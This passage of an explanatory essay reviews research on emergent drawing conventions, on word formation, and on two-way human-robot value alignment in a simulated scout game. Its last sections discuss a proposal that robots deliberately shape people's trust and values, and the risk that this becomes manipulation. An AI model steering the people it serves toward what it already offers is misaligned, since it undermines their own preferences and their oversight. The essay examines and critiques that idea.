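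With visual theory of mind, the agents could communicate about half of the objects almost immediately. Agents without it struggled for hundreds of rounds of training and produced abstract marks from the start. Some of the advantage may come from extra search, because senders with visual theory of mind could at first make ten drawings and send the best one. Spiegel and colleagues' methods also aren't entirely natural, because successful senders in the digit experiments received a larger reward when the receiver was more confident, and a real sender could only guess at the receiver's confidence.

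The two studies together suggest that theory of mind matters most at the beginning, when someone has to make a crude drawing that a partner can interpret before they have agreed on what drawings mean. Once the partner can interpret the drawing, a shared interest in saving effort can turn it into a symbol. Qiu and colleagues' sender could already draw before the game began, so their experiment covers this second stage and provides little evidence about the first.

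### The same trade-off in English words

A sparse drawing saves effort but risks being misunderstood. Zhu returned to this trade-off in *Rational Communication Shapes Morphological Composition* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of why real languages name a new thing with one combination of morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) rather than another. The English word "computer" combines "compute" and "-er", the Chinese word combines "electric" and "brain", and the Finnish word combines "knowledge" and "machine".

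Yang and colleagues used a version of the Rational Speech Act model in which the speaker also takes account of the effort of producing an expression. They scored each possible combination as

score = α × fit with the meaning − β × cost + a constant.

Fit depends on how similar the morphemes are in meaning to a definition of the new word, as measured with a modern language model. Cost depends on features such as length, syllable count and how common the morphemes were at the time. The program learns the weights α and β from examples.

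The data were 4,323 English words that first appeared between 1820 and 2019. For each of 864 test words, the program ranked the real combination among up to 1,024 alternatives made from morphemes available at the time. Ranking by effort alone favoured low-effort nonsense, such as "ed" plus "ing" for "saucepan", while ranking by meaning alone favoured repetition, such as "cynic" plus "cynic" for "cynicism". Using both, the program ranked "laundry" first.

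Combining cost and meaning gave a small overall gain. The better of the two combined models ranked the real word among its top 20 candidates 20.94% of the time, compared with 19.19% for meaning alone, a difference of about 15 words out of 864. Yang and colleagues also measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a word ranked first, 1/2 for a word ranked second, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.031 for cost alone, 0.047 for meaning alone and 0.050 to 0.053 for the two combined models. A less constrained model, which could combine the same underlying features in any way, reached 0.096. Yang and colleagues call the effect modest and conclude that word formation depends on more than these two pressures.

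The program ignores order, so it treats "compute" plus "-er" and "-er" plus "compute" as the same combination, although no English speaker would. Using a modern language model to judge how well people would have understood a new word in, say, 1850 is also a problem. The model was probably trained on many uses of the real word and none of the invented alternatives, which may make the real word look easier to understand than it was when it was new.

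## How robots and people learn each other's goals

The drawing agents adapted to each other over thousands of rounds. But a person working with a robot may correct it only a dozen or so times, so the robot has to learn more from each correction. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, addressed this by giving robots a model of the person as a helpful teacher. They also had the robots explain their plans so the person could see what needed correcting. "In situ" means that the robot and the person both learn during the task itself.

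Suppose a person weighs safety at 0.7 and speed at 0.3. The robots estimate the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, but the person believes this estimate is correct. The robots will take risks, and the person will see no reason to correct them until something goes wrong. Bidirectional value alignment means bringing the robots' estimate closer to the person's true weights, and the person's belief about that estimate closer to the estimate itself. If both match exactly, everyone is working with the person's true weights.

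In the doctoral dissertation *Communicative Learning*, lead author Yuan (2022) explains that the robots have no goals of their own. They act on their current estimate of what the person wants, so "the robots' weights" always means that estimate. Yuan and colleagues call a set of weights a "value function", but not in the reinforcement-learning sense.

A more common way to learn what people want is inverse reinforcement learning. Like inverse planning, it works backwards from recordings of an expert's actions to infer the reward that would make those actions sensible. It needs good recordings, which are expensive or impossible to get in some medical and military work, and the recorded experts are usually doing their jobs rather than teaching. Yuan and colleagues wanted robots to learn without demonstrations, from a few answers people give during the task.

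### The scout game

The robots in the study are three simulated scouts in a browser game. They must find a safe path across a 20-by-20-tile map, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the upper left. They see what is on a tile only when they get close. A human commander sees what the scouts have discovered but cannot steer them.

The team has four goals: to arrive quickly, investigate suspicious devices that may be bombs, explore the map and collect gold bricks. These goals conflict, since a detour to investigate a device takes time. The commander, but not the scouts, can see how much each goal matters, shown as percentages that add up to 100. Yuan and colleagues used seven sets of percentages. In four sets one goal dominates, in two sets two goals matter equally, and in one set every goal matters except collecting gold.

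In each round of communication, each of the three scouts proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one. The scouts then update their weights. If the commander accepted a scout's route, the scout follows it as far as possible. If not, the scout makes a new plan using the updated weights and carries it out without asking again. This prevents the commander from steering the scouts by rejecting every proposal until the right route comes up.

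Yuan and colleagues' scouts propose the plan that looks best under their current weights. If all three routes avoid the suspicious devices, the commander can tell that the scouts give too little weight to bombs. A robot designed only to learn quickly would instead ask about the routes it was least sure of. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because such questions make a robot look unreliable and reveal little about its current weights.

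### Learning from yes and no

Level-1 theory of mind, in this study, is the assumption that people tend to accept what serves their goals. For each proposal, the scouts compare plans that include it with plans that leave it out. They score a plan by multiplying what it achieves on each goal by the weight of that goal and adding up the results. They then assume that

P(accept) = exp(β₁ × score with) / [exp(β₁ × score with) + exp(β₁ × score without)].

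The constant β₁ sets how closely the person's answers follow the scores. After an answer, the scouts move their weights in the direction that makes the answer more probable:

new weights = old weights + η × g,

where η is the step size and g is β₁ times the difference between what the person's choice achieves and what the scouts expected on average. The program then makes sure that the weights are still positive and add up to 1.

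In an example with made-up numbers, including a single proposal achieves 1 on bombs and nothing else, while leaving it out achieves 1 on time and nothing else. All four weights start at 0.25, so the scouts think acceptance and rejection are equally likely and expect 0.5 on both bombs and time. The commander accepts, which gives 1 on bombs and 0 on time, so g is +0.5 for bombs and −0.5 for time. With η = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the weight on bombs rises to 0.30 and the weight on time falls to 0.20. The other two stay at 0.25.

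Level-2 theory of mind adds the assumption that the commander is trying to teach. A commander who knows the scouts' current weights, and how a level-1 scout would change them, should prefer the answer that brings them closest to the true weights:

P(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ × distance²),

where "distance" is how far the weights would be from the true ones after that answer. The scouts can't calculate this exactly, because the true weights are what they are trying to find. They use the result of the level-1 update as a stand-in and then take a further step:

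final weights = level-1 result + 2β₂η² × (g for the actual answer − average g over all possible answers).

In the example, a rejection would have led to 0.20 for bombs and 0.30 for time. The squared distance between these values and the stand-in is 0.02. With β₂ = 10, the scouts conclude that a teacher would accept with probability 0.55 and reject with probability 0.45. The average g for bombs is then about 0.05, which is 0.45 less than the actual g. Multiplying this difference by 2 × 10 × 0.1², or 0.2, gives an extra 0.09. Bombs end up at about 0.39 and time at about 0.11.

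Yuan and colleagues compare this further inference to the one in the warm-coffee example. But with only one proposal, it only moves the scout's weights further in the same direction. A level-1 scout with a step size of 0.28 would end up with the same weights. The larger step would also increase the error caused by a careless answer. The two levels can differ in direction only when the commander answers several proposals at once, because a level-2 scout compares the whole combination of answers (one of eight for three proposals) with the alternatives.

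### The experiment

Students at two California universities played the game in three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also got a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as being among the fastest 1% of the routes considered. The third group got a full explanation that also covered the drawbacks and how the scouts' weights were changing. A scout might say that it was prioritizing speed over exploring and collecting.

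Yuan and colleagues had 148 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks. They then removed 13 outliers, which left 45 participants in each group.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' weights and the true weights | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Did people's estimates of the scouts' weights improve during the game? | No | Yes | Yes, and they were the most accurate |
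| Average rounds of communication | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |
| Outliers removed | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The agreement scores are Kendall rank correlations, which compare how two lists rank the goals. Identical orders score 1, opposite orders score −1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If there are no ties, a score of 0.2 means 60% of the pairs of goals are in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would get half right. So the scouts learned something in every group, but even with full explanations they were some way from knowing what the commander wanted. The measure also ignores the size of the weights, so scouts that put 0.3 on a goal whose true weight is 0.7 get full credit if the order is right.

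The scouts learned fast, and their agreement with the true weights levelled off about a quarter of the way through the game, after roughly four rounds. People's estimates of the scouts' weights levelled off later, halfway through the game with full explanations and three-quarters of the way through with brief ones. Without explanations, people knew no more about the scouts' weights at the end than at the beginning, even after watching the scouts make and carry out plans for about 20 minutes.

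The benefit of explanations is the best-supported finding, because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups designed to differ only in the explanations they received. The size of the benefit is less certain. Yuan and colleagues identified outliers by their alignment scores, the outcome they were measuring, and removed more from the full-explanation group than from the others. That group also spent about ten minutes longer on the game. Its better estimates are not very surprising either, since the full explanations nearly contained the answers to the questions the researchers then asked.

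People in the full group understood the scouts better than people in the brief group did, but they did not clearly teach them better. The scouts' agreement with the true weights did not differ significantly between the two groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had too much else to think about, and that yes-or-no answers may be so simple that a rough idea of the scouts' plans is enough.

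Explanations made no significant difference to trust either. The researchers asked people how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts were to cause harm. Since the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, people may have had little reason to distrust them.

### Did theory of mind help?

All the groups played with scouts that used the same learning algorithm, so the experiment can show the effect of explanations but not of theory of mind. To test theory of mind, the researchers would have needed another group that played with level-1 scouts. Neither the main text of the study nor Yuan's dissertation reports such a comparison. The level-1 scouts would also need a well-chosen step size, since a larger step can have much the same effect as assuming the teacher is helpful.

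The results even raise some doubt about that assumption. Level-2 scouts treat the commander as knowing their current weights, but people who received no explanations knew these weights no better at the end than at the start. If teaching depended heavily on this knowledge, people who received full explanations should have been the best teachers, but they were not clearly better than those who received brief ones. But the simple yes-or-no answers may have hidden a real difference.

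Other tasks provide better evidence. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, the 2021 paper that introduced the learning rule, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues compared programs that took into account that a helpful teacher had chosen their examples with programs that treated the examples as ordinary data. The teacher-aware programs learned faster in several tasks when another program was the teacher. They also did better when people chose example moves to teach them where the rewards were on a small map. These results support the general idea, although a teacher can help more by choosing a good example than by accepting or rejecting someone else's plan.

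Yuan and colleagues also did not report whether teams with better alignment performed better at the task, leaving that to future work. It seems likely that scouts with more accurate weights would score higher. The game also gave people their goals, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. A real user might not be able to say whether saving ten minutes is worth missing half the map, and might answer differently from one day to the next.

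### Links to the work on signs

The scouts shorten their explanations when they would otherwise repeat themselves. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from the study of animal communication, where "ontogenetic ritualization" describes how two individuals can turn an ordinary action into a signal by repeating it. For example, a young chimpanzee raises an arm to hit another in play, and after enough games the raised arm alone becomes an invitation to play.

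This resembles how people's drawings of a theatre shrank to a line and two circles. But the drawing agents arrived at their short forms through training, while the researchers wrote the short forms of the scouts' explanations in advance, so no new convention emerged between the scouts and the commander.

Yuan and colleagues cite the group's 2020 work on inferring false beliefs from video, and Qiu and colleagues cite the scout study in their paper on drawing. Yuan's dissertation describes the scout game and a referential game as two cases of "communicative learning", in which a teacher and a student each keep a model of the other's mind. In the referential game, two programs learned to pick words that ruled out the other objects on display. Qiu and colleagues' drawing agents had no model of each other's minds. All these projects could be seen as steps towards machines and people adapting to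 each other, but that is an interpretation. The citations don't show that the drawing results shaped the design of the scouts, or the other way round.

### Two-way alignment outside the game

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the scout study as part of a programme on explainable AI, which aims to make systems' decisions understandable to users. In an interview quoted in BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, Zhu said that most teams in the programme had followed a "passive machine–active user" approach. The user inspects the system to try to understand it, but this does not change how the system makes decisions. Zhu gave the example of a voice assistant that repeats a mistake after its owner has corrected it.

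Zhu and several co-authors had earlier used a physical robot to study how explanations affect people's trust, in *A tale of two explanations* (2019). Yuan and colleagues list that work among systems that let users inspect their decisions, and present the scouts as the next step because the scouts also change their behavior.

The two-way idea can apply to more than goals. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, includes the scout game alongside robots that ask questions when an instruction is ambiguous and robots that move in ways that show a partner how far they can reach. Hua Shen and colleagues use "bidirectional alignment" more broadly still in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, where the human side includes how people adapt their thinking and behaviour to AI in general. In the scout game, the human side is only how well one person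 can tell what three robots think that person wants.

In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) developed a method for household robots with language models to learn preferences from instructions and from the adjustments people make around the home, whether or not those people mean to teach. Zilong Zheng, a co-author of the scout study, also worked on this paper. It deals with how robots learn about people, but its summary does not cover people learning what the robots have concluded.

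In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues question the assumption that people know what a robot currently believes. In their model, the person estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions and chooses how to teach it accordingly. They tested the model in two simple simulated tasks, one of which involved choosing ingredients for a dish that only the person knew. The robot became more confident of the person's true preferences with this model than with three other methods.

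The people in these tests were also simulated, and the researchers could vary how consistently these people chose the best action. People who chose almost at random never gave the robot enough information to learn from. The most consistent people worked out the robot's beliefs fastest, but the robot learned less about their preferences than about those of somewhat less consistent people. Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that a person can know exactly what a robot believes while the robot is still wrong about the person. The scout experiment gave a similar result, since the people who understood the scouts best were not clearly better at teaching them.

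### Could people end up giving in?

"Two-way" alignment can sound like a compromise between robot and person. A person who keeps hearing the robot's reasons might start to want what it already offers. The robot's estimate of the person's wishes would then be right, but only because the wishes had changed.

In the scout game, this would not count as success. The person's weights are fixed, and only their idea of what the robots think has to change. In the interview, Luyao Yuan described the result as alignment "anchored by the user's true value". As a definition, this answers the objection well. But the weights stayed fixed in the experiment because the researchers had assigned them and kept them on the screen, so it can't show whether people would hold on to preferences of their own.

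Some features of the scouts would need more care outside a game. The scouts chose the form of their explanations partly based on how satisfied the person had been with earlier ones, and people may prefer pleasant explanations to informative ones. The brief explanations, which mentioned only benefits, helped the scouts learn about as well as the full ones did but left people with a less accurate idea of the scouts' goals.

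Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that people's expectations and values change as they deal with machines, and that a robot should deliberately influence a person's state of mind to keep them satisfied over the long term. For example, a robot that detects a loss of trust might work more slowly for a while to win it back.

Tsoi and colleagues recognize that a robot that can influence someone for the better can use the same means to manipulate them, a problem they call "influential inseparability". They reply that robots affect people whether or not anyone plans for it, and that designers can limit only the influence they have modelled. They suggest, for example, capping how quickly a robot may change someone's trust. This is a reasonable argument for measuring influence but a weaker one for rewarding robots for it, because the safeguards are still only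 suggestions. The one experiment they report shows that people can tell when someone is driving a robot badly on purpose. A cap on the speed of change would also not determine which changes were good for the person. That question did not arise with the scouts, because the right answer was shown on the commander's screen.
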